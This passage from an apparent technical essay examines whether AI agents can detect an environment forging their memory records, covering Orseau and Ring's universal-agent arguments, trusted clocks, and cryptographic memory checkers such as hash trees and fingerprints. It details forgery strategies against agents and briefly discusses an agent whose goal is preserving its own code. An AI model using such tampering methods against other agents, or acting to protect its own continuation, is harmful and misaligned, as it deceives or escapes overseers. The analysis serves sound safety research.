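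Such queries may reveal what a capable agent knows about the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that one can approximately reconstruct a sufficiently general and near-optimal agent's knowledge of its environment by querying the agent as a black box. An earlier theorem of this kind applied only to deterministic agents that could observe their whole environment. Cifuentes removed both restrictions, so acting at random does not prevent the reconstruction. An environment that can reset an agent's memory may be able to make many such queries without the agent remembering them.

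### Adding a clock

Suppose the agent has a counter that goes up by one at every step and that the environment cannot alter. The counter needs very little trusted memory, since 20 bits can count to a million. The agent compares the counter with the number of entries in its record, and if they match, the record is watch-consistent.

The procedure in Theorem 2 now fails in its first round. With N = 10, the counter reads 10 when the record has five entries. The environment cannot supply the five missing entries through real steps, because each real step adds only one.

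The clock also prevents the environment from getting two responses at the same time step. If the record has had the right length at every step, the agent has had exactly one memory of each length, and the environment has seen it act once on each. If the environment changes an observation that the agent has already acted on, then to pass the check, the new record must list the action that the agent's policy would have chosen after the changed observation. The environment has never seen the agent act on that version of the past.

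With a trusted clock, a forger needs to be able to predict the agent. If the policy ignores the detail the forger has changed, such as the colour of a wall, the forger may still know the action. Otherwise, it has to guess or calculate what the agent would have done.

### Agents that settle into a routine

Orseau and Ring asked how well three universal agents would resist such a forger. The agents differ only in what they maximise. A prediction-seeking agent scores 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. A reward-seeking agent, such as AIXI, maximises the rewards it receives. A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can.

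Orseau and Ring call their three conclusions about these agents "statements" rather than theorems, and support them with "arguments" because full proofs would need more formal machinery. All three concern deterministic environments.

According to Statement 1, some environment can alter a prediction-seeking agent's record infinitely often while keeping it both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. The argument begins with a limit on the agent's errors. If there are two possible observations, the agent predicts the one with more weight behind it, so each error eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true environment is never eliminated. If it started with weight w, the number of errors n must satisfy

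w ≤ 1/2^n, and therefore n ≤ log₂(1/w)

An agent that gave the true environment a weight of 1/2^20 at the start will make at most 20 errors, however long it runs. It can predict perfectly by repeating one action for ever. Orseau and Ring infer that its behaviour eventually becomes computable.

They then consider two honest environments. One always produces the observation 0 and the other always produces 1. Let T be a number of steps after which the agent has settled into computable behaviour in both. The forging environment produces zeros for T steps. It then replaces the agent's entire memory with the one it would have had in the environment of ones, switches back at the next step, and continues to alternate. With T = 3, the agent's memory looks like this:

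| Start of step | Observations in memory |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

If T were 100, the environment would make 900 alterations in the first 1,000 steps, each replacing the whole past. The agent would not notice its failed predictions. At step 5 it expects another 1, but its next memory contains only zeros, and an agent with that past would have expected a 0.

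To write these records, the environment needs the agent's actions in both pasts. The first T actions form a finite list, so some program has the correct list built in. After that, the agent's behavior has settled, and a program can compute its actions. This shows that a suitable forging program exists, but not how to find it.

The weakest step is the claim that the agent will settle into a fixed routine. Such a routine would let it predict perfectly, but this does not prove that it will adopt one. Its calculations are incomputable, and it might keep choosing between almost equally good actions in a way that no program could reproduce.

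Statement 2 makes the same claim about reward-seeking agents. It relies on Orseau's earlier result in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average performance would eventually approach the best possible in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that Orseau disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

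Ring and Orseau use the same reasoning for an agent that wants only to preserve its own code. Whenever the agent takes action 0, the environment deletes the code for one step. Eventually the agent stops taking action 0, because the possible benefit of trying it again no longer outweighs the expected loss. If action 0 later becomes harmless, the agent never finds out. An agent that has settled on action 1 is also easy to imitate, so an environment can alternate between two false pasts as before.

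The agent might protect itself by continuing to explore. Lattimore and Hutter designed a reward-seeking agent that does this. At step k, it begins a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. Over a million steps, it makes about 14 bursts, totaling roughly 100 exploratory actions. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value to the agent by the same proportion (geometric discounting), its average performance approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment.

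Orseau and Ring reply that even an exploring agent must follow a computable strategy most of the time in some environments. Their argument still works if the forger can predict when the agent does so. The bursts of exploration in Lattimore and Hutter's design begin at random, so no program can predict them, but the forger may not need to. When the agent explores, its actions depend only on the random numbers and the time, not on its observations. If its routine action is also the same in both false pasts, the environment can copy the agent's real actions into both records and change only the observations.

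Copying is less likely to work against BayesExp, another agent designed by Tor Lattimore. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes BayesExp as exploring whenever its record suggests that enough is left to learn, so it may explore at different times in the two pasts. Orseau and Ring also consider an agent that encrypts its record, but this works only if the environment lets the agent influence what goes into its memory.

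### An agent that seeks knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent keeps a weight for every environment that fits its history, as AIXI does, but it ignores rewards. Its utility after a history is

u = −(total weight of the environments that still fit the history)

It therefore prefers actions whose results will rule out a lot of weight. Suppose four environments remain, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. All four predict a dark lamp in the left corridor, so going left would rule out nothing. In the right corridor, the first and last predict a lit lamp and the other two predict a dark one. Each pair has a total weight of 0.5, so going right will rule out half the weight whether the lamp is lit or dark. An agent that looks one step ahead will go right.

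According to Statement 3, an environment can alter this agent's record only finitely many times if the record is to stay both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. The argument relies on a theorem from Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour becomes optimal by its own standard for a certain class of horizon functions, which set how much weight the agent gives each future step.

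1. Suppose some program can keep predicting the agent's actions correctly. Let q₁ be the true environment.
2. Construct a second environment, q₂, that runs this program at each step. If the agent takes the predicted action, q₂ returns the same observation as q₁. If it takes any other action, q₂ returns a different observation.
3. The agent always takes the predicted action, so it never sees a difference between q₁ and q₂ and can never rule out q₂.
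4. By Orseau's theorem, however, the agent should eventually try an action that separates them. This is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

The second step works only because a program makes the predictions, so q₂ is a program too and is one of the environments the agent considers. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that no computable policy can perform optimally on average in every deterministic computable environment. Their environment runs the agent's policy and gives a reward of 0 for the action the policy chooses and 1 for any other action. In general, the construction fails against an incomputable policy, because the resulting environment is incomputable too.

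Orseau and Ring then reason that forging the agent's history "should require" predicting its actions, which they have just argued is impossible. This step is weaker than the contradiction before it, which concerns a program that follows the agent through one continuing history. The argument does not cover a forger that invents a new past each time and so needs correct actions along many different histories, each of finite length.

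Even if Statement 3 is correct, "finitely many" forgeries can still be a large number. For any number, such as a million, some environment has a built-in list of the actions needed to make that many forgeries, so no single limit applies to every environment. The last successful forgery may also stay in the agent's memory forever, since the environment can stop making changes.

An agent that detects a forgery may later forget it, because the environment writes the agent's next memory state. The agent would need trusted memory for a record of the detection as well as for the clock.

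### Changing a record without predicting the agent

Orseau and Ring caution that a full proof of Statement 3 would have to show that the environment cannot turn the current record into another acceptable one by a simple transformation, such as swapping all the zeros and ones. They rule out this swap because the agent's first action is always the same, so the swapped record would begin with the wrong action.

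For some policies, such transformations are easy to find. For example, one record of the odd-or-even policy has observations 1, 0, 1, 1 and actions 0, 1, 1, 0. If the forger swaps the first two observations, only the action between them has to change. The new record has observations 0, 1, 1, 1 and actions 0, 0, 1, 0, and it passes the check. The forger can do the same with any two neighbouring observations that differ, without counting the earlier 1s.

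A similar transformation can defeat a knowledge-seeking agent. Suppose its initial weights give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which the observation symbols 0 and 1 are swapped. An easy way to get such weights is to average any set of weights with its mirror image. Orseau and Ring require only that the weights are positive and sum to at most 1.

The agent's utility depends on how much weight an observation rules out, and with these weights a sequence of observations rules out as much as its mirror image does. Write ō for the mirror image of the observations o, ρ(o | a) for the weight of the environments that produce o after the actions a, and π(o) for the actions that the policy chooses. Then

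ρ(o | a) = ρ(ō | a) for all o and a, and therefore π(o) = π(ō)

The agent would have taken the same actions in the mirrored past, so an environment can invert every recorded observation at every step and leave the real actions in place. The record always has the right length and agrees with the policy, so Statement 3 is false for an agent with these weights. This is consistent with the claim that the agent is unpredictable, because the environment never predicts an action.

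This trick may not work with less symmetrical weights, but proving Statement 3 for a particular agent would require showing that no other transformation works either. A reward-seeking agent is less vulnerable to this form of the trick, because inverting an observation usually changes the reward it contains.

### Knowledge-seeking in a random environment

The knowledge-seeking agent in Statement 3 was designed for deterministic environments. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said the agent can mistake noise for information and might stare at a detuned television forever.

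Suppose a sign beside the robot shows one of eight colours at random, and every environment the agent considers gives each colour a probability of 1/8. The agent's formula treats seeing a colour like an observation that leaves 1/8 of the weight, which looks better than the 1/2 it expects from the right corridor. The agent will therefore keep watching the sign, although it learns nothing from it.

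The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) reproduces this behaviour in a grid world with a noise source next to the starting square. Two versions of the agent stop exploring and watch the noise. One uses the utility given above, and the other maximises the entropy, or unpredictability, of its observations. A third version, KL-KSA, ignores the noise.

KL-KSA comes from Orseau et al. (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*. It maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in. For a single action a, this is

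G(a) = Σ over ν of w(ν) × Σ over o of ν(o | a) × log₂[ ν(o | a) / ξ(o | a) ]

Here w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν, ν(o | a) is the probability it gives to observation o, and ξ(o | a) is the weighted average of ν(o | a) over all environments. For the coloured sign, every environment gives the same probability as the average, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent expects to learn nothing. In the right corridor, environments with half the total weight predict a lit lamp with certainty, and the rest predict a dark one. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 whichever prediction is correct, so the agent expects to gain one bit.

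Maximising information and maximising entropy are equivalent in deterministic environments, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The two differ only when the environment is random. Orseau et al. prove that KL-KSA learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape.

The argument for Statement 3 needs the first of these properties, because q₂ differs from the true environment only in the results of actions that the agent never takes. The same reasoning may therefore extend to KL-KSA, but the conclusion would have to be probabilistic, because an environment that can toss coins may guess an action correctly. With two equally likely actions, the probability of guessing n independent actions correctly is only 1/2^n. Simple transformations would also remain a problem, since swapping the names of the observations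 does not change the information they carry.

### When the environment is as powerful as the agent

Orseau and Ring assume that every environment is a computer program, while universal agents are incomputable. Leike and Hutter show how large this gap is for knowledge-seeking agents. For any margin above zero, some policy within that margin of the best possible is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses about each action that eventually settle on the right one, but never indicates that they have settled. A forging environment has to write the agent's next memory after a finite time, so it may write a wrong guess.

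An environment that could consult the agent's policy would not have this problem. It could keep two complete false pasts and show the agent each in turn. At each step, the agent provides the next action for the past it currently remembers, and the environment consults the policy for the next action in the other past. It could do this forever, even against a knowledge-seeking agent with a trusted clock. This would not contradict Orseau's theorem, because the environment is not among the programs that the agent considers.

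Adding such environments to the ones the agent considers does not solve the problem. Suppose they include a version of q₂ that uses the agent's policy and differs from the true environment only when the agent takes an action its policy does not choose. A deterministic agent can never rule this version out, because it only takes actions its policy chooses, and for those q₂ returns the same observations as the true environment.

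Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that an agent that reasons by updating probabilities usually has to be more powerful than its environment. They show how to avoid this with a reflective oracle, which Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI also uses. The oracle answers whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, and it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p.

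This freedom prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 0 or 1, and then outputs the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle has to answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, which makes the program's two outputs equally likely.

Leike and colleagues use the oracle to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best policies for reward-seeking agents uncertain about the other members of the class. An agent can then consider environments that contain agents as powerful as itself. But an environment with access to the same oracle can also run the agent's policy. If the policy is deterministic, the environment can calculate the actions the agent would have taken in any false past. If the policy is random, the environment can draw actions with the policy's probabilities, so the likelihood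 test will not help the agent.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats reflective oracles as a distantly plausible model of real agents, but says it is hard to justify assuming that all the agents use the same oracle.

The forger does not need an oracle if the agent is one that someone could build. Such an agent runs on a computer, perhaps with a source of random numbers, so anyone with its code and a comparable computer can run it too. To begin alternating between two pasts after T steps, the forger has to calculate T actions for the invented past. After that, the forger needs only one extra calculation per step, which takes about as much computing as the agent itself uses. This assumes that choosing an action takes a similar amount of computing in both pasts.

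Lattimore and Hutter argue that the world does not generally behave like an adversary built around one agent's policy, since such an environment would have to be roughly as complex as the policy itself. They add that if the environment is itself a learning agent, the two could enter an unlimited arms race of complexity. An agent might try to stay ahead by keeping its code secret, but Orseau said in the interview that such obscurity can only delay someone who wants to tamper with a memory, even one in a natural brain.

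## Protecting a large record with a small trusted memory

An agent with only its memory state cannot distinguish two pasts that lead to the same state. If it also has storage that the environment cannot alter, the two pasts may leave different contents there, in which case a test can distinguish them. A trusted clock needs very few bits, but it checks only the length of the record. With a few hundred bits, an agent can also detect changes to the record's contents.

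Bill Hibbard suggested this in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, in reply to Orseau and Ring. He granted that an agent seems to be in a hopeless position if its whole memory can be changed. But he thought a more realistic agent would have a small secure memory, which the environment can neither read nor modify, and a larger vulnerable one. The agent could keep secret keys in the secure memory and use them to authenticate the rest.

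Orseau and Ring had already objected that encrypting the history works, at best, when the environment lets the agent modify its own memory. An environment that records only zeros does not allow this.

Trusted memory weakens this objection because the agent can write to it directly. The objection still applies to schemes that also require the agent to store extra data in its ordinary memory.

### Keyed tags and replay

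Hibbard had in mind message authentication codes. Such a code is a function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short tag, for example of 128 bits. Someone who lacks the key cannot feasibly work out the tag of a new message, even after seeing the tags of many others. The agent stores each entry together with

tag(i) = MAC(key, i, entry i)

When the agent later reads entry i, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. A forger who edits the entry has one chance in 2^128 of guessing the new tag. The calculation includes the position i because a forger could otherwise swap two entries along with their tags.

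Unlike the recomputation check, tags also stop a forger who can run the agent's policy, because that forger still lacks the key.

However, tags do not protect against replay, which means putting back an old version that was once valid. Suppose the robot keeps a map as well as a history. On day 1 it writes "left lamp: lit" on the map, with a tag. On day 3 it finds the lamp dark and rewrites the line. If the environment has kept a copy of the first version, it can put that copy back on day 4. The tag is still correct, because the robot made it. Dating the tags would help only if the robot remembered when it last changed each line, and that would take trusted memory that grows with the map.

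A plain history is less vulnerable because the agent never revises an entry. If it numbers its entries by a trusted clock, only one valid version of entry i ever exists. The environment can still restore an earlier, shorter record by deleting the latest entries, as in the procedure from Theorem 2, but the agent can detect this from the clock. Most agents, however, also keep summaries, plans or estimates that they update.

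### One fingerprint for the whole record

To prevent replay, the agent can keep a value in trusted memory that depends on the entire current record. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, such as 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs.

The agent starts with a fixed value h(1) and updates it with each new pair of action and observation:

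h(t + 1) = H(h(t), a(t) o(t))

Only the latest value needs to stay in trusted memory. At the next step, the agent repeats the calculation on the old part of its record and compares the result with the stored value. It then adds the newest pair.

In the four-day example, the environment replaced the robot's record of left–dark, right–dark, left–dark with one that began left–lit, left–dark, right–lit, and the robot could not detect the change. If the robot keeps a hash of its day-4 record in trusted memory, it can detect the forgery, because the first three entries of the day-5 record give a different hash. The robot can now check Orseau and Ring's condition that each memory is a prefix of every later one.

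This scheme also works in the environment that records only zeros, since the agent adds nothing to its ordinary memory. But the agent has to reread the whole record at every step. AIXI does that anyway, but it would take too much computation for a real agent with a long history.

Cryptographers call a checking procedure noninvasive if it stores nothing in the untrusted memory except the user's own data. *The Complexity of Online Memory Checking*, by Naor and Rothblum, describes a result by Miklós Ajtai. If the trusted memory grows only as the logarithm of the record's size, a noninvasive procedure has to read an amount of the record that grows as some power of that size. This holds even if forgers have only realistic computing power. An agent that can't store extra data in its environment can therefore still detect forgeries, but it may have to read much more of the record to do so.

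### A tree of hashes

If the agent can store extra data, it can use a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree after Ralph Merkle, to check a single entry without reading the others. With eight entries, the agent first hashes each one to get h(1) to h(8). It then hashes these in pairs, so that h(1–2) = H(h(1), h(2)), and does the same with the results until, after three levels, one hash is left, called the root. The agent keeps the root in trusted memory and everything else in ordinary memory.

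To read entry 5, the agent fetches the entry and three stored hashes, and works its way up:

| Calculated value | Inputs |
|---|---|
| h(5) | entry 5 |
| h(5–6) | h(5) and the stored h(6) |
| h(5–8) | h(5–6) and the stored h(7–8) |
| root | the stored h(1–4) and h(5–8) |

It then compares the result with the root in trusted memory. If a forger has changed entry 5, the change carries through to the computed root. The forger can also supply false values for the three stored hashes, but would have to find a hash collision to produce the correct root from any false input.

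Before changing entry 5, the agent makes the same check so that it doesn't build on false hashes. It then recalculates the values in the table from the new entry and replaces the root. If the environment later restores the old entry and all the old hashes, the calculation gives the old root, which doesn't match the new one, so the agent can detect replay as well as edits.

A tree for about a million (2^20) entries has 20 levels. To read an entry, the agent fetches 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and its trusted memory still holds only 256 bits. The rest of the tree takes about 67 megabytes of ordinary memory. Each doubling of the record adds one more hash to every read.

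The scheme needs no secret key. Even if the environment has the hash function, the tree and the root, it must find a collision to alter the record undetected. Trusted memory therefore only needs to be protected from changes, whereas Hibbard's keys must also be kept secret.

The agent needs full collision resistance because the environment chooses the observations. The environment could prepare two observations with the same hash, show the agent one, and later replace it with the other in the record. For a good 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^128 hash calculations. A machine that made 10^18 of them per second would need about ten trillion years. Matching the hash of an entry that the environment did not choose would take about 2^256 calculations.

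If a check fails, the agent knows that something has changed, but it cannot recover the original from the hashes. The environment can still destroy the record. The tree also cannot reveal that an observation was misleading when the agent first received it, because the stored entry is an accurate copy of what the agent received.

### Memory checkers

*Checking the correctness of memories* (Blum, Evans and colleagues, 1991) introduced the general problem. A memory checker is a procedure that stands between a user and a large untrusted memory. When the user asks to read or write an item, the checker makes its own requests to the memory, then either returns the correct answer or reports a fault. It may make a mistake only with small probability, however the memory behaves.

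The trusted space p is the number of bits the checker keeps in trusted memory between accesses, and q is the number of queries it makes to the untrusted memory for each access. For the hash tree with n entries, p is 256 and q is roughly proportional to log n. The checker may use unlimited working space during an access, as the agent in Orseau and Ring's model may within a step.

With a hash tree, the checker learns after every access whether the answer was correct. Cryptographers call this online checking. In offline checking, the checker handles a batch of accesses and only afterwards decides whether all the answers were correct.

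A batch checker can compare everything it has written with everything it has read. It stores each item with the time of writing. Whenever it reads an item, it writes the item back with the current time. At the end it reads the whole memory once. If the memory has worked correctly, each thing written has been read exactly once. The next table shows what happens when the environment replays the robot's old map entry between times 3 and 4.

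| Time | Access | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | record the left lamp | | left, lit, 1 |
| 2 | record the right lamp | | right, dark, 2 |
| 3 | update the left lamp | left, lit, 1 | left, dark, 3 |
| 4 | look up the left lamp | left, lit, 1 | left, lit, 4 |
| 5 | read everything | left, lit, 4 and right, dark, 2 | |

The robot has read "left, lit, 1" twice and has never read "left, dark, 3", so the two lists do not match. It does not need to store the lists, because it can use a secret function to assign a number to each item and keep one running total for reads and another for writes. It also has to reject any item with a time later than the present.

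Each access requires only one extra read or write. The final reading covers all n items, but the average work per access stays constant if the robot makes at least n accesses between final readings. The disadvantage is that the robot detects forgeries late. At time 4 it believes that the left lamp is lit, and it may act on this before it discovers the forgery.

*Offline Authentication of Untrusted Storage* (Clarke, Gassend and colleagues, 2002) extended batch checking to handle an active attacker and combined it with online checking in a hybrid scheme for file systems and databases. An agent could similarly use a hash tree for entries that affect irreversible actions and check the others in batches.

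### Forgers with unlimited computing power

Collision resistance protects the agent only from forgers with realistic computing power. The environments that Orseau and Ring consider have no time limit, so such an environment could search for a collision. But if the trusted memory is also secret, the agent can protect itself without assuming anything about the forger's computing power.

Write the record as numbers m(1), …, m(k), each smaller than a large prime P. The agent picks a random number r below P, keeps it secret, and calculates the fingerprint

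F = m(1) × r + m(2) × r² + … + m(k) × r^k, modulo P

A different record m′ of the same length has the same fingerprint only if r solves the equation

(m(1) − m′(1)) × r + … + (m(k) − m′(k)) × r^k = 0, modulo P

This equation has at most k solutions. The forger does not know r, so each attempt succeeds with probability at most k/P. With a million entries and P = 2^61 − 1, the probability is less than one in a trillion. The agent has to keep r and F secret, which takes 122 bits of memory. It can use the clock to check the length.

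More computing power would not help the forger, because the only thing it can observe that depends on r is whether the agent has raised an alarm. Even an environment that can calculate every action the agent's policy would choose cannot reliably pass this check.

The remaining problem is that the agent has to read the whole record each time. It can reduce this by dividing the record into chunks and keeping a separate fingerprint for each, so that it reads only one chunk per access. But smaller chunks mean more fingerprints in trusted memory. Naor and Rothblum proved that no online checker can avoid this trade-off when the forger has unlimited computing power:

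p × q must be at least of the order of n

For a record of a million bits and 1,000 bits of trusted memory, the agent has to read about 1,000 bits per access, ignoring constant factors. The chunk method meets this bound up to constant factors, but those factors can matter in practice. For example, with 20-bit fingerprints, 1,000 trusted bits cover about 50 chunks of 20,000 bits each. The agent then has to read 20,000 bits to check one chunk, and each forgery has up to about a 0.1% chance of passing.

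The proof uses a problem from communication theory. Alice and Bob each have a string of n bits, and they share no random numbers. Each sends one message to Carol, who has to decide whether the strings are equal. László Babai and Peter Kimmel had shown that the product of the two messages' lengths must be at least of order n. In a memory checker, the trusted memory corresponds to Alice's message, and the bits read from the untrusted memory correspond to Bob's. Naor and Rothblum had to extend the result because a checker can also leave extra data where the forger can see it.

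They proved the bound for an easier task than memory checking: deciding whether the original file is still recoverable. Testing a few random samples of an error-correcting code isn't enough for this task. The samples can reveal whether a memory is close to a valid encoding, but these methods assume a limit on the number of errors. A forger who can rewrite everything can replace the memory with a valid encoding of a different file, just as it can replace a history with a different policy-consistent one.

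The hash tree does far better than the bound allows, with p = 256 and q of about 20 for a million entries, so it must depend on a limit to the forger's computing power. Blum and colleagues built an online checker with q of order log n by assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to invert. One version needs no secret memory and uses a weaker hash function than a collision-resistant one.

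Naor and Rothblum also proved a converse. If some efficient checker beats the bound by more than a certain constant factor, then one-way functions exist, or at least functions that are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths. Without such functions, a forger with realistic computing power could watch the checker, learn which parts of the memory it was likely to read next, and carry out the attack that otherwise requires unlimited power.

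### The minimum cost of checking every access

Even with one-way functions, online checking has a minimum cost. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2009 that q must be at least of order log n / log log n for checkers that read fixed locations for each request. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2024), in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*, extended this to every online checker, including those that choose locations at random or depending on what they have just read. Their bound is

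p ≥ n / (log n)^O(q)

If the trusted memory is substantially smaller than the record, with p at most n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε above zero, then (log n)^O(q) must be at least n^ε. Taking logarithms shows that q is at least of order log n / log log n. For a million entries, log n is about 20 and log log n is about 4.3, so the ratio is about 4.6, compared with 20 for the ordinary hash tree. This comparison is rough because it ignores constant factors. Boyle and colleagues also constructed a checker that meets the bound without secret memory, but it needs a stronger assumption about one-way functions.

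The proof shows that a checker that makes too few queries could compress random data, which is impossible. In the simplest case, the checker makes one query per access, and each bit of the record has its own fixed query location.

1. Alice has a random string x of n bits and wants to send it to Bob. They both begin with the same copy of a memory in which the checker has stored n zeros.
2. Alice uses the checker to write a 1 wherever x has a 1. This changes both her copy of the memory and the checker's trusted state.
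3. She sends Bob only the new trusted state, which has p bits.
4. Bob uses the checker to read every position, with the new trusted state and his old copy of the memory. He resets the trusted state after each read.

In effect, Bob carries out a replay attack on the checker. Where x has a 0, the relevant location has not changed, so the checker returns 0. Where x has a 1, the location's old contents would give the wrong answer, so the checker must either report a fault or return 1. Bob can therefore tell the two cases apart and recover all n bits of x from a message of p bits, so p must be at least n.

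A checker that makes more queries can look at the same location for many different positions, as a hash tree does with the hashes near its root. Almost every read by Bob would then fail. Boyle and colleagues therefore have Alice send the current contents of the most frequently read locations too. They reduce the number of 1s in x to k, so that Bob's reads seldom touch the other locations that Alice has changed. If there are |H| frequently read locations with w bits each, Bob learns at least a constant fraction of k bits, and

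p + |H| × w must be at least of order k

The difficult part is showing that the cutoff for "frequently read" can always be set so that k is much larger than |H| × w. To do this, Boyle and colleagues set aside a middle group of locations that most reads avoid entirely. A smaller q lets them make the gap larger, which leads to the bound on p.

A checker can use fewer queries to read if it uses more to write. Dwork and colleagues designed trees in which reading takes about log n / log d queries and writing takes d times as many, or the reverse, for any chosen d. With a million entries and d = 32, this is about 4 queries for one operation and 128 for the other, again ignoring constants. An agent that writes an entry once and consults it often would want reading to take fewer queries. But if reading takes only a constant number of queries and the trusted memory is substantially smaller than the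 record, writing must take at least some fixed power of n. Whether writing in a constant number of queries forces reading to take that many is still open for checkers in general.

### Batch checking and quantum queries

These bounds do not apply to batch checkers, because Bob's method depends on getting a verdict after each read. A batch checker would return the old zeros without reporting an error. It would detect the fault only at the end, so Bob would learn that something had changed but not where.

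As a result, batch checking can take a constant average amount of work per operation without any assumption about one-way functions. If the trusted memory is secret, log n + log(1/ε) bits, up to a constant factor, are enough to check n entries with an error probability of ε. For a million entries and an error probability of one in a million, this is about 40 bits times that constant. Naor and Rothblum note that no batch checker can use less, apart from the constant.

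A checker that uses quantum bits can also get below the p × q bound. In *Quantum Online Memory Checking*, van Dam and Yuan (2009) designed one that gives a verdict after every access and needs on the order of log n quantum bits of trusted memory. The number of quantum bits it exchanges with the untrusted memory grows only as a power of log n. The checker stores the record in an error-correcting code and keeps several copies of a quantum fingerprint, which is a quantum state that depends on every bit of the encoded record. At each access, it gets new fingerprints from the untrusted memory and compares them with its own.

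An unchanged record always passes the comparison. If any two valid encodings differ in at least a fraction δ of their bits, a forger who replaces one with another passes a single comparison with probability at most 1 − 2δ + 2δ². For δ = 0.1 this bound is 0.82, so 24 copies reduce the probability to below 1%. A forger who makes the change gradually, over many accesses, is more likely to be detected.

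The method requires a memory that can be queried at all its locations at once, in a quantum superposition, which is impossible with a notebook or an ordinary disk. Van Dam and Yuan left open whether quantum trusted memory would still help if the checker could make only ordinary queries to the rest of the memory.

### How secure the assumptions are

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If P equals NP, one-way functions do not exist, because every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. The problem was still open in December 2026. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

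A related assumption fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for formulas with n variables. OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves this, and Anthropic independently published another in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

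2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

This grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for any c above zero, but only slightly. If the hidden constant is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2^100 variables. Older 3-SAT algorithms had an exponent of about 0.39n, so the new one would be slower at these sizes. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method practical solvers use.

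The result does not rule out one-way functions in general, because they only need to resist attacks that run in polynomial time, and the new running time is far above any polynomial. The stronger assumption behind the optimal checker by Boyle and colleagues is also unaffected. It requires inversion to take at least about 2^(n^ε) time for some ε above zero, and the new running time exceeds this for every ε below 1. The lower bounds on p and q do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

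The refutation does rule out one very strong kind of one-way function. A consequence that Fortnow mentions implies that if a Turing machine with several tapes can compute a function in linear time, inverting the function can't require time 2^(cn). This makes no difference for practical hash functions. To use a 3-SAT algorithm against SHA-256, a standard 256-bit hash function, an attacker would have to describe its calculation as a formula with tens of thousands of variables. Even an algorithm that took time 2^(0.1n) for n variables would then need far more than the 2^128 steps needed to find a collision by trial and error.

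The AI laboratories' work on cryptography is more directly relevant, but they have published few details. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were mathematical and posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not name the affected algorithms. US agencies had referred to the findings three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three agencies said in a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

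The two companies also stated that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to resist quantum computers. This is indirect but useful evidence about hash functions, because one of these standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from them, and a serious enough weakness in them would break it. But SLH-DSA relies mainly on properties weaker than collision resistance, so its safety doesn't guarantee that a hash tree is safe from an environment that chooses the observations.

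Anthropic had published two other attacks in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another that applies to a shortened version of the AES cipher, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the ten in full AES-128. Neither attack affects systems in use or concerns a hash function. The AES result is still relevant to keyed tags, since some authentication codes use AES.

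An agent could protect its memory even if public-key cryptography were impossible, because tags and efficient memory checkers need only one-way functions, and the agent doesn't have to share its key. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo called a world with one-way functions but no public-key cryptography "Minicrypt". Strangers there could not agree on a secret key over an open line. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes because the internet is already moving to new algorithms, but made an exception for the possibility that "we live in Impagliazzo's Minicrypt".

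Hash functions have failed before, with researchers publishing collisions for the widely used MD5 in 2004 and for SHA-1 in 2017. An agent that expects to keep its record for decades should be ready to check the whole record and build a new tree with a newer hash function while the old one is still secure. If it has secret trusted memory and can reread the whole record, it can instead use the polynomial fingerprint, which does not depend on unproved assumptions about computation.

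## Comparing the record with copies and outside witnesses

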